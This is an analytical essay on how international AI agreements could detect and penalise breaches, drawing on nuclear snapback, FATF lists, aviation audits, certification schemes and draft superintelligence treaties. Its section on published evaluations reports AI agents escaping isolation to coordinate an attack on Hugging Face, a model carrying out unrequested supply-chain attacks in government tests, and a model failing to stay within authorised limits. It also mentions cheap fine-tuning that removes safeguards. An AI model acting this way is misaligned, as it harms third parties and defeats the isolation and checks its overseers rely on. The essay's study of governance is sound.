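AI chips often break, which can cause false alarms. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and 5 per cent of them fail each year. About 14 would then stop responding on an average day, so a rule that shut down the building whenever a chip stopped responding would shut it down almost daily. If the rule instead applied only when more than 30 chips stopped responding in a day, and failures were independent, chance failures would trigger it less than once in fifty years. But someone who removed two or three chips a day would usually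 stay below that threshold too, so the monitor would also have to count the losses over months and inspect the broken chips.

The snapback's 30-day delay is a partial remedy because it gives the accused state time to explain and the accuser time to withdraw the notification. For AI, the deadline would have to suit the speed of the violation. A three-month training run would be a third finished after 30 days, so the chips might have to run at reduced capacity in the meantime.

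### When a great power leaves or refuses

Russia and China have shown that a permanent member of the UN Security Council can declare an automatic penalty void. If the accused state is a great power, it can do the same and threaten to retaliate. Making the penalty automatic takes away that state's vote against it, but the penalty still works only if other countries stop selling it chips or buying its products.

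If the locks on the chips hold, licences held by the verifier come closest to a penalty that works against a great power without anyone else's help. The great power's government could still assign thousands of engineers to break the locks, seize foreign-owned chips on its territory, or build chips without locks. Because such licences could work against either the United States or China, neither is likely to accept them unless the other does too.

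The threat to leave can also weaken a penalty before anyone uses it. Resolution 2231 records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. On 9 September 2025, during the 30 days, Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on how inspections could resume. After the sanctions returned, its foreign minister said the Cairo agreement no longer applied.

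### Pressure on the monitor

Inspectors gain credibility from having no say over penalties, and they would lose much of it if their report triggered a penalty automatically. If a report of more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations stopped a country's chip imports the next morning, its government would have a strong reason to dispute the estimate, the choice of inspectors and the budget.

The snapback kept the IAEA from triggering sanctions directly, because a government had to file the notification and defend it. An AI agreement could combine this requirement with Goldschmidt's idea. A report of a suspected breach would automatically give inspectors more access, such as the right to read a data centre's logs. Cuts in chip sales or computing capacity would follow only if a member state filed a notification based on the report, and members could still vote to stop them. The monitor's finding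 would by itself trigger only the extra access, which helps inspectors test whether the finding is right.

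## Penalties imposed by states and markets on published findings

Some monitors only publish their findings, and governments, banks and customers each decide whether to penalize the offender. No central body votes on penalties, so no one can veto them, but they are not guaranteed either. The best-developed examples are in anti-money-laundering and air safety, and both have served as models for AI governance.

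### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from hiding illegal money in the banking system. It now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and most other governments have promised through regional bodies to follow its 40 Recommendations. The Recommendations are not legally binding, and FATF cannot impose sanctions.

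Experts from other governments review each country in what FATF calls a mutual evaluation. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains the two sets of ratings they give. The first measures whether the country has the laws and institutions that each Recommendation requires, on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. The second measures how well the system works in practice, with a rating from high to low on each of 11 outcomes. A country with enough poor ratings becomes eligible for listing, but has some time to improve before FATF names it publicly.

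Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates. The "black list" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two. FATF's member governments decide by consensus which countries to list, so politics can influence listing much as it influences decisions by the IAEA's Board. Unlike with the IAEA, no further collective decision is needed for a country to suffer once it is listed.

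Most of the pressure comes through banks, which regulators fine for failing to check their customers. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in the United States after it handled more than $400 million for a money-laundering network without reporting it in time, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). A bank that fears such a fine may choose to delay payments from a listed country, charge more for them, or stop doing business there. American banks' legal duties come from US law, and grey-listing does not by itself require them to apply stricter checks to every customer with links to the country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

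FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan that covered bank supervision, company ownership records and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete. Inspectors then visited to check that the reforms were working, and FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

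### What listing does to laws and to money

Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls this process "unofficial market enforcement". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works when investors trust an organisation's assessments and the monitored countries compete for investment.

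To test whether listing changed countries' laws, Morse compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made financing terrorism a serious crime. In 2009, the year before FATF began its current lists, none of the countries it later listed had such a law, while about 20 per cent of those it never listed did. In a talk recorded by the UCLA Burkle Center, she reported that almost all listed countries had a strong law within 60 months, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Overall, listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. The listed countries for which cross-border banking mattered most acted fastest, which fits her explanation.

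FATF listed the countries with the weakest rules, which had the most left to fix, and gave each of them a plan that set out what to change. Some of the difference may therefore come from clear instructions and the attention of senior ministers, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and not from fear of the banks. But the gap is very wide, and Morse notes that unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil took longer to pass comprehensive laws than some listed ones.

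The evidence that listing costs a country money is more mixed. Morse also studied quarterly data on cross-border bank lending from 2010 to 2015 and found that lending to listed countries was about 14 per cent lower, but missing data left ten listed countries in her sample. When other researchers reran the analysis with all 47 countries listed in the period and 88 that never were, they found a fall of less than 3 per cent, which they could not distinguish from chance. They found no clear loss of foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either. They suggest that banks learn little from FATF's verdict on a whole country because they have many conflicting lists to consult and can buy detailed information about individual customers.

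In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a newer study, Inter-American Development Bank economists Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) did find a loss. They compared the money that flowed into each country with an estimate of what would have arrived without the listing, given economic conditions at the time. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $260 million to $520 million for a country with a quarterly GDP of $20 billion. To separate the effect of the list from weaknesses that investors already knew about, they then looked only at the days or months close to publication and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies and on countries that trade a lot.

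These results are hard to reconcile fully because they use different samples, financial measures and statistical methods. But a government decides whether to comply before it knows how much it would lose from being listed. If ministers expect a large loss, they may pass the law even if listed countries lose little on average. L in the earlier condition for compliance is therefore the loss they expect. This deterrence could weaken if governments compared their experiences and found that listed countries had done fairly well.

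Market penalties also tend to persist after the official listing or sanction ends. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of their lost inflows after FATF removes them from the list, probably because a bank that has closed its accounts in a country has little reason to pay to reopen them. Morse makes a similar point about companies that stayed out of Iran after governments had lifted sanctions. A state has less reason to comply if it expects the penalty to continue afterwards.

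Banks' penalties also hurt people who are not responsible for the failings. In her talk, Morse described Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge local businesses more. Vanuatu and Nauru had none for a time. FATF's reviewers have also found that new laws often achieve little. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had a low rating for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. An AI monitor could find the same pattern if countries passed a model AI safety law but employed no staff to apply it.

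### Who decides to restrict an airline

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum standards for air safety. Its auditors check whether each government can supervise its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and ICAO publishes how far the government meets the standards. If the auditors find that a government is failing to control an immediate risk, ICAO can announce a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground an airline.

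Governments can refuse to recognise a foreign pilot's or aircraft's certificate if the standards behind it are weaker than those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), because the 1944 treaty that created ICAO obliges them to recognise only certificates based on standards at least as strict as ICAO's. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that Chinese law contains the same condition. The United States and the European Union each decide by their own procedure when to restrict foreign airlines, and neither simply adopts ICAO's findings.

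| | ICAO | US Federal Aviation Administration | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | Governments | Governments whose airlines serve the US or want to | Airlines and the governments that supervise them |
| Evidence | Its own audits | Its own assessment against ICAO standards | ICAO audits, inspections of aircraft at European airports, other countries' bans, and more |
| Possible result | A published report or warning | No new routes for the country's airlines | A partial or complete ban |

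The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends its own team to assess the foreign regulator. If the regulator fails, the country's airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they cannot add routes or sell seats through American partners. The EU relies on ICAO's work more directly. Its law requires the European Commission to consider ICAO audits, among other evidence, when it judges whether a foreign regulator can do its job. A committee of experts from the member states advises the Commission, and an airline may defend itself before it is banned.

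The decisions of ICAO, the FAA and the EU can diverge widely, as they did over Thailand. In June 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern there, mainly because the Thai regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. That December the FAA downgraded Thailand after its own assessment, while the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

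The audits therefore give other governments information and a common standard, while each government still makes its own finding. This protects ICAO, because a country that loses its routes to Los Angeles has to take its complaint to the US government. It also makes errors less harmful, since a second team checks the first team's work before a penalty follows. But governments need enough experts to do that checking. Few countries could send a team to examine how another country supervises its AI developers, so most would have to copy the decision of one that could.

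The International Maritime Organization audits governments but has no enforcement powers. Trager and colleagues describe how ports can delay, detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short of the organization's standards.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues apply these models to civilian AI, which they define as all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Its auditors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed minimum standards and enforced them. The country's own regulator would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would learn fewer of the companies' secrets. A country without the staff for this could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

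Governments would impose the penalties through their own laws. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from an uncertified jurisdiction and refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs there. The organisation would only grant or withhold the certificate.

Under this basic version, each government would be tempted to leave the penalties to others. Suppose an uncertified country offers cheap AI services. A government that bans them gives up the savings, while one that keeps buying gains customers for its own industry and still benefits from the pressure its neighbours apply. If enough governments keep buying, the uncertified country loses almost nothing.

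The stronger version makes the trade laws a condition of certification, after some years' notice. A government that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, and every certified country would have to stop trading AI with it. Trager and colleagues observe that this reverses the usual collective action problem, because governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules.

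The import ban would be difficult to apply to many products. A customs officer can read the label on a chip but cannot tell whether the engineers who designed a car used a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues point to techniques that mark digital files and record who has handled them, and to the forestry industry, where certifiers follow wood from one certified company to the next. A developer that wanted to hide a model's origin could remove the marks or sell access through a company in a third country. Bans on chips and on direct access to foreign models would probably be easier to enforce than bans on every product made using them.

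Governments would also have to make the bans consistent with trade law, an issue Trager and colleagues discuss in an appendix. A country that lost its certificate could accuse the others of protecting their own AI companies, and some of them might well be doing so.

### A small country and a great power

The stronger version depends on the certified group offering more than the country outside it. In the following example, a government's AI trade is worth 80 a year if it trades with everyone.

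| Uncertified country | Value of AI trade with it | Value of AI trade with the certified group | Better choice if it cannot have both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state | 2 | 78 | Keep the certificate |
| A great power | 50 | 30 | Give up the certificate |

The small state could not hold out for long, because it would lose access to advanced chips, which it cannot make, and its software companies would lose their foreign customers. Its nearest neighbours would gain only 2 by helping it and would lose 78. If it had simply lacked the staff to supervise its data centres, a plan like Côte d'Ivoire's would give it a way to return to compliance.

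If the great power were the United States, the same rule could break up the group. A government that depended on American chips and models would be better off giving up its certificate. Each departure would make trade with the remaining members less valuable, so some governments that had meant to stay might also leave. The rule penalizes whichever side of the market is smaller, even if the other side broke the agreement.

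In December, FATF (2026) published its evaluation of a great power, the United States, which its reviewers had visited in March. The country was rated high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and fully or largely met 30 of the 40 Recommendations, ABC Color reported. But the reviewers found that criminals could still hide behind anonymous companies, and that lawyers, accountants and estate agents were still not covered by comprehensive rules. Transparency of ownership received the lowest possible rating, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). FATF did not put the United States on the grey list, but gave it three years to fix the main problems and placed it in "enhanced follow-up", which means more frequent reporting.

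It is not clear that FATF favoured the United States. On paper it treated the United States more strictly than Canada, which received high or substantial ratings on only six outcomes that autumn but went into the ordinary follow-up process because it had no low ratings and fewer gaps in its laws. The record on company ownership rules is more discouraging. FATF failed the United States on them in 2016. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American owners and companies formed in the United States, which removed nearly everyone the law had covered. FATF could publish its criticism, but banks around the world need dollars and are unlikely to avoid American customers because of it.

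In 2019, the European Commission published its own list of countries with weak controls, which contained ten jurisdictions that were not on FATF's list, according to LexBlog. Four of the places on it were US territories, including Puerto Rico. The US Treasury told American banks to ignore the list, and Saudi Arabia protested its own inclusion. Within a month, the EU's member governments had unanimously rejected the list.

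China can also retaliate against a penalty. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China responded with tariffs of 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that foreign manufacturers need for motors and electronics. In May both governments agreed to cut the tariffs by 115 percentage points.

Foreign regulators can penalize even a great power in some markets. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and European regulators followed a day later, while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Boeing lost billions of dollars. The foreign regulators needed no permission from the United States, and the restriction cost them relatively little because their airlines had other aircraft to fly. A ban on one unsafe AI model might work similarly if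 buyers could switch to a competitor, but a ban on all American models and chips would be much harder to sustain.

Trager and colleagues try to give the great powers reasons to join and stay in the system. They suggest starting with a smaller group of countries and writing protections for states with leading AI companies into the organisation's rules. They also list weighted votes, permanent board seats and decisions by consensus as ways to give some states more influence. Any of these could make it easier for the United States or China to sign, but a member with enough votes on the board could also keep its own certificate after a breach, using its veto at the certification stage rather than the punishment stage.

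Their proposal also excludes military programmes, so if a government moved a forbidden training run from a company to its defence ministry, the certificate would no longer cover it.

### Suspending compliance or leaving

When trade penalties cannot hurt the violator enough, its rivals can stop complying with the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. The convention has a special rule for treaties under which one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as it would in many disarmament agreements.

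The United States used both responses against Russia. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The United States could then build such missiles too, but Russia kept the ones it had. The United States was more restrained over New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. After Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States stopped sending it data about American missiles and refused visas to its inspectors. It said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons and would reverse these steps if Russia complied again.

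An AI agreement could set out a similar series of steps in advance. If China found that the United States had hidden a training run, it could first stop sharing its own data-centre logs, then raise its own training limit by the size of the American breach, and leave the agreement only if neither step worked. The monitor's published estimate of the breach would help other countries judge whether China's response was proportionate.

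Suspension is harder to aim at one country in AI than in trade, though. A government can raise tariffs against one country and keep them low for everyone else, but if China responded to a US violation by training a more powerful model, the effects would not be limited to the United States. If the agreement exists because such models are dangerous to everyone, China's response would expose Brazil and Kenya to the same danger, although neither had broken any rule.

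### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a government would see a rival's attempt to gain sole control of vastly superhuman AI as a threat to its own survival, and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each side would hold back because it expects the other to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it.

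The attacker would begin by spying on the project. It could then covertly damage the training run, for example through a cyberattack that corrupts the software or disrupts the data centre's power or cooling. If that failed, it could attack openly and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this standoff already exists. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and give each other enough information to avoid attacks by mistake.

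Unlike a trade ban, sabotage can hurt the United States or China directly, without any third country taking part. A successful attack also damages the forbidden project, so it both punishes the violator and reduces its gain from the violation.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could not see enough to make deterrence work. Chips and electricity use are imperfect signs of progress, and a better algorithm could let a developer advance quickly without a visible new building. Spies might miss the dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence agencies have many ways into AI companies, including employees and their messages, and that deterrence has never required perfect knowledge. Their reply is reasonable for a project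 that employs thousands of people in huge data centres, but less convincing for a project's final weeks, when an attacker would have to decide quickly what a sudden improvement meant.

The threat may also not be credible. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and a government might prefer to live with the breach. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang place it first, but it may only delay development, because developers keep copies of their models and engineers remember what they have learned. If attacks continued for years, each side would also learn to defend against the other's methods.

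A trusted monitor could make such a standoff less dangerous by confirming that a suspicious data centre was doing permitted work. A numerical training limit would also give both sides a clearer warning line than "an attempt at dominance", because they would almost certainly disagree about what counts as one. But if rivals treated a finding of a breach as a reason to attack, the accused government might shut inspectors out, as Iran has done, and the monitor could no longer prevent mistaken attacks.

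### What published evaluations have changed at AI companies

No treaty body yet inspects AI developers, but outside evaluators, including METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, have begun to publish unwelcome findings about them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

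OpenAI had already paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios's reporting in August and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September. It announced this on 18 August, eight days before METR's report, and restarted the large run two days after the report. The incident and OpenAI's own investigation therefore explain the pause better than METR's publication does. METR may still have influenced the company in private, and managers may have acted early because they knew that a report was coming.

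The institute's results on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, also came out too late to affect the decision to release it. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, and The Next Web reported the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The institute had tested an earlier version with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, that version completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software that others would install, compared with 6.3 per cent for the previous model. The version that OpenAI sells refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI may have used the results to improve those safeguards, since the institute tested the model before its release, but that would be an effect of the testing rather than of publication.

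At about the same time, OpenAI shelved a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could give later reports more influence, because evaluators would see problems before a release, but either company could withdraw its promise.

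In all of these cases, companies were making decisions about their own products. None of them had broken an international limit, and no government had to choose between obeying a treaty and protecting a national champion. A company may also accept a two-week pause far more readily than a government would accept a permanent limit on its AI industry. The cases are therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about what a treaty monitor could achieve by publishing its findings.

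Banks pay attention to the FATF's money-laundering lists because a regulator may fine them for dealing with the wrong customer. A business that buys access to an AI model usually faces no such risk when an evaluator criticises the developer. An agreement could change this by having governments hold cloud companies, insurers or large customers responsible for using models from a developer that had refused inspection. Those firms would then have their own reason to read the monitor's reports.

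## How draft AI agreements divide the two tasks

Since 2023 researchers have written several draft treaties that would limit AI training worldwide. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Three other proposals are detailed enough to show who would inspect, who would find a breach, who would penalise it and which governments could block each step.

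Two of the three drafts come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its writers say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same text but gives most of the power to the United States and China.

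The third proposal, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), would use two separate agreements. One is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the other on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the IAEA's inspectors help verify.

| | Superintelligence Agency draft | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The agency's staff | Member states, above all the United States and China | National regulators, which an international agency monitors |
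| Who finds a breach | The agency, though each state can also judge for itself | Mainly each state, on its own evidence | The agency, by refusing a certificate |
| Who penalises | Individual states | Individual states | States that export chips |
| Who can block | Eight of 15 council members, or a host that rejects the inspectors | The United States or China, or a host that rejects the inspectors | Any large exporter that keeps selling |

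### What counts as a breach

Both MIRI-linked drafts ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and put runs above 10<sup>22</sup> under supervision. They also require states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared data centre. Even at top speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to do 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a developer could hardly exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> limit using unmonitored chips.

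In the earlier hypothetical about an undeclared training run, inspectors who found hidden chips still had to work out what the chips had been used for. Under these drafts, a large undeclared cluster is itself a breach, which inspectors can establish by counting the chips.

The drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so both drafts assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A measurement of computing use can therefore support the most serious accusation in the agreement, even against a company that only miscounted its use.

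Training methods that need less computing would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which 16 unmonitored H100s could do in nine days at top speed. They would therefore also ban research into better training methods.

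A ban on research is much harder to monitor than a limit on chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors from both countries could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, few enough to track many of them. Each government would punish its own researchers through a national agency. This punishment could deter a scientist who works against the government's wishes, but would be useless if the government had ordered the research.

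### An agency with its own inspectors

The Superintelligence Agency would have a conference of all members, a 15-member Executive Council and a technical secretariat, much like the OPCW. Article III in *If Anyone Builds It* reserves five Council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and fills the other ten by election. Each Council member has one vote and none has a veto. A majority can approve most decisions, including a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but appointing or dismissing the Director-General requires a two-thirds vote.

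The agency's staff would also supervise declared training. Before a run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the state would have to hand over the training code and let staff see the data under supervision. The agency could refuse the run if it did not get enough access, or pause it later if the model showed worrying abilities. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead unless the agency had extended the deadline.

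It would keep information about declared runs secret unless it decided that a run had broken the treaty. It would then have to give every member enough information to judge the case independently. This combines two models described earlier. The staff reach a conclusion, which the CTBTO's analysts may not do, but governments also get the evidence they need to disagree.

Article X of *If Anyone Builds It* gives a host 24 hours to open a suspected site once the agency calls for an inspection. In the meantime, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But both the host and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help only if governments had accepted enough names before the dispute began. Article X does not specify what happens if the host rejects every inspector.

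This inspection would be harder to start than an OPCW inspection. On a council of 15, the agency draft requires eight votes to start an inspection, while the OPCW's three-quarters rule would let one go ahead unless 12 members voted to stop it.

### An agreement run by the United States and China

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, who can add others. The Council makes all its decisions by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that Board has a veto. Their other precedents, the treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles, fit better because each side inspected the other under those treaties.

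The technical body would mostly coordinate what the member states do. A training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in any member state would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either could block it by refusing or by not answering. Under the agency draft, a run could eventually proceed without a response. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical software, but the United States or China could veto the exemption.

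The Council would also appoint the technical body's director and set its budget, which Council members would fund. Since both decisions would require consensus, the United States or China could leave the body without a director or a budget, much as the United States left the WTO's Appellate Body without judges.

Scher and colleagues accept this because they think no agreement can work without both the United States and China. They want each to be able to verify the other's compliance while giving up as little autonomy as possible. An American inspector's report of a hidden Chinese cluster would probably convince Washington, but Brazil or India would have less reason to accept it and no neutral inspector to ask. Other countries had the same difficulty when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile and Russia denied it.

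### Action on a state's own evidence

Neither draft lets its technical staff impose sanctions on a state. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* leaves this to the members, any of which may take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and using military force to destroy AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a state should first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish a statement naming its target and the conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

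In practice, the state that wants to act would judge whether the evidence is credible and the case urgent. The Executive Council would review the action only afterwards, and could take it up under the treaty's article on disputes. So a penalty could come before any finding by an international body, the reverse of the IAEA's procedure. This avoids the veto and most of the delay, but a state could bomb a harmless building because its analysts had misread a satellite image.

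The monitoring agency could still require the attacker to stop by certifying that the dangerous work has ceased. This would give the accused state a strong reason to admit inspectors. It would also give the attacker a reason to put pressure on the inspectors.

The promise not to retaliate would bind only members. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Charter takes precedence over other treaties. A country bombed for training a model could therefore make a good case that the attack was illegal.

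Article XV of the draft agreement in *If Anyone Builds It* is also meant to stop states from escaping their obligations by withdrawing. A departing member would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently, and other states could still act against it. North Korea kept its nuclear plants when it left the NPT. The draft would prohibit the equivalent for chips, but if a state refused to comply, other states would still have to force it to.

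In Scher and colleagues' draft, enforcement likewise starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and may go on to disrupting the work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members need not enforce the ban against countries outside the agreement, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against those countries. A government that disliked a particular sanction could meet this duty by not obstructing it.

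### Belfield's certificate for chips

Belfield divides the two tasks most cleanly. An International AI Agency would help harmonise national rules on frontier AI and check that countries apply them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without a certified set of rules from importing advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies and could halt a training run that broke the rules.

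To find hidden runs, an auditor could send an encrypted question to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with a run that nobody reported. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the work it was doing.

Trager and colleagues propose a similar certification scheme with wider trade bans. In Belfield's version, the agency imposes no penalty, but refusing a certificate is very close to one if the chip agreement works. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear technology because many steps in their production involve only one to three companies. Each controlled item of dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A chip ban would therefore need the cooperation of only a few exporting countries, but any one of them could make it fail.

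Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project. The countries that can withhold chips would then also own the leading project. If the agency refused a certificate to a competitor of that project, the competitor would have reason to suspect those countries of influencing the decision.

### A suspected data centre in a small state

Suppose satellite images show a new building beside a dam in a small member state, and electricity data show that it draws a steady six megawatts. The state has not declared it. The building could hold about 4,000 H100s with their cooling, which at 40 per cent of their top speed would do 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a week. It could also be a cryptocurrency mine, which may look much the same from above.

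Under the agency draft, any member could ask for an inspection. The Council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, and the host would have another 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors could be inside within two or three days of the Council taking up the case, if the host had already approved some of them. The case could be closed if they found computers for mining cryptocurrency, but if they found 4,000 H100s, they could report a breach without knowing how the chips had been used. A host that refused entry would face sanctions from any members that chose to impose them, and perhaps sabotage.

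Scher and colleagues' procedure could be as quick if the United States and China both wanted the inspection. But if a Chinese company owned the building, China could refuse the inspection, and the other members could not overrule it. China would then be protecting the small state, as Syria was protected on the Security Council.

Belfield's agency would ask the national regulator why it had missed the building. If the agency got no good answer, it could withdraw the country's certificate, and exporters would stop selling the country advanced chips. The 4,000 chips already in the building would keep working, so the penalty would mostly affect what the country could do later.

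Smugglers could weaken the penalty further. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, $160 million would buy around 5,000 H100s, more than enough to fill the building.

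### The same building in the United States

If the building were in Nevada and China had the satellite images, the United States would have one of 15 votes under the agency draft, so eight other members could order an inspection. The Council can order only 20 inspections a year in any one country unless it votes to raise the limit, which gives a large country more room to hide a site than a small one. The United States could also reject the inspectors or refuse to let them in. Members could then see that it had refused, so they would learn more than if a veto had blocked the inspection from the start.

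After that, the draft offers only an appeal to the Security Council, sanctions, sabotage or force, and these face the same obstacles as any other attempt to penalise a great power.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the process would stall earlier, because the United States could refuse to approve the inspection. China would still have its own satellites and spies, its inspectors in declared American data centres, and interviews with American researchers. It could also offer asylum to an American whistleblower.

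China could also penalize the United States. Its inspectors could refuse, without anyone else's vote, to approve any new American training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The United States could do the same to China. But the draft makes it easier to retaliate than to find out the facts, and China would have to decide on its response without the inspection that could have shown whether the building held AI chips or a cryptocurrency mine.

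The refusals would also affect only runs that the United States declared. If the Nevada building housed a secret government project, the project could continue while ordinary American companies had their runs refused.

Belfield's chip ban would have little effect on the United States. Taiwan makes the chips that American companies design, but it depends on American weapons for its defence and would be very unlikely to stop the sales. If the building were in China, the ban would add less than it seems, because the United States already restricts sales of its best chips there. Losing a certificate would hurt most in a country that has full access to advanced chips but cannot make its own.

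### Changes too small for inspectors to see

All these versions of the case involve a building that can be found, but Gomes points out that some of the most dangerous changes to a model need very little computing. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets the public download it. The training uses far fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so inspectors under the MIRI-linked drafts would correctly report no breach.

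Gomes argues for an international institution with a role similar to the IAEA's. Chips would record training, developers would test models before release, and much of the punishment would come from ordinary law. Companies that deployed a dangerous modified model could be sued for damages, and smugglers could face criminal penalties. Courts in many countries already have these powers, but the powers would do little against a government that modified a model for its own use. Gomes accepts that liability law mostly fails to address non-commercial misuse.

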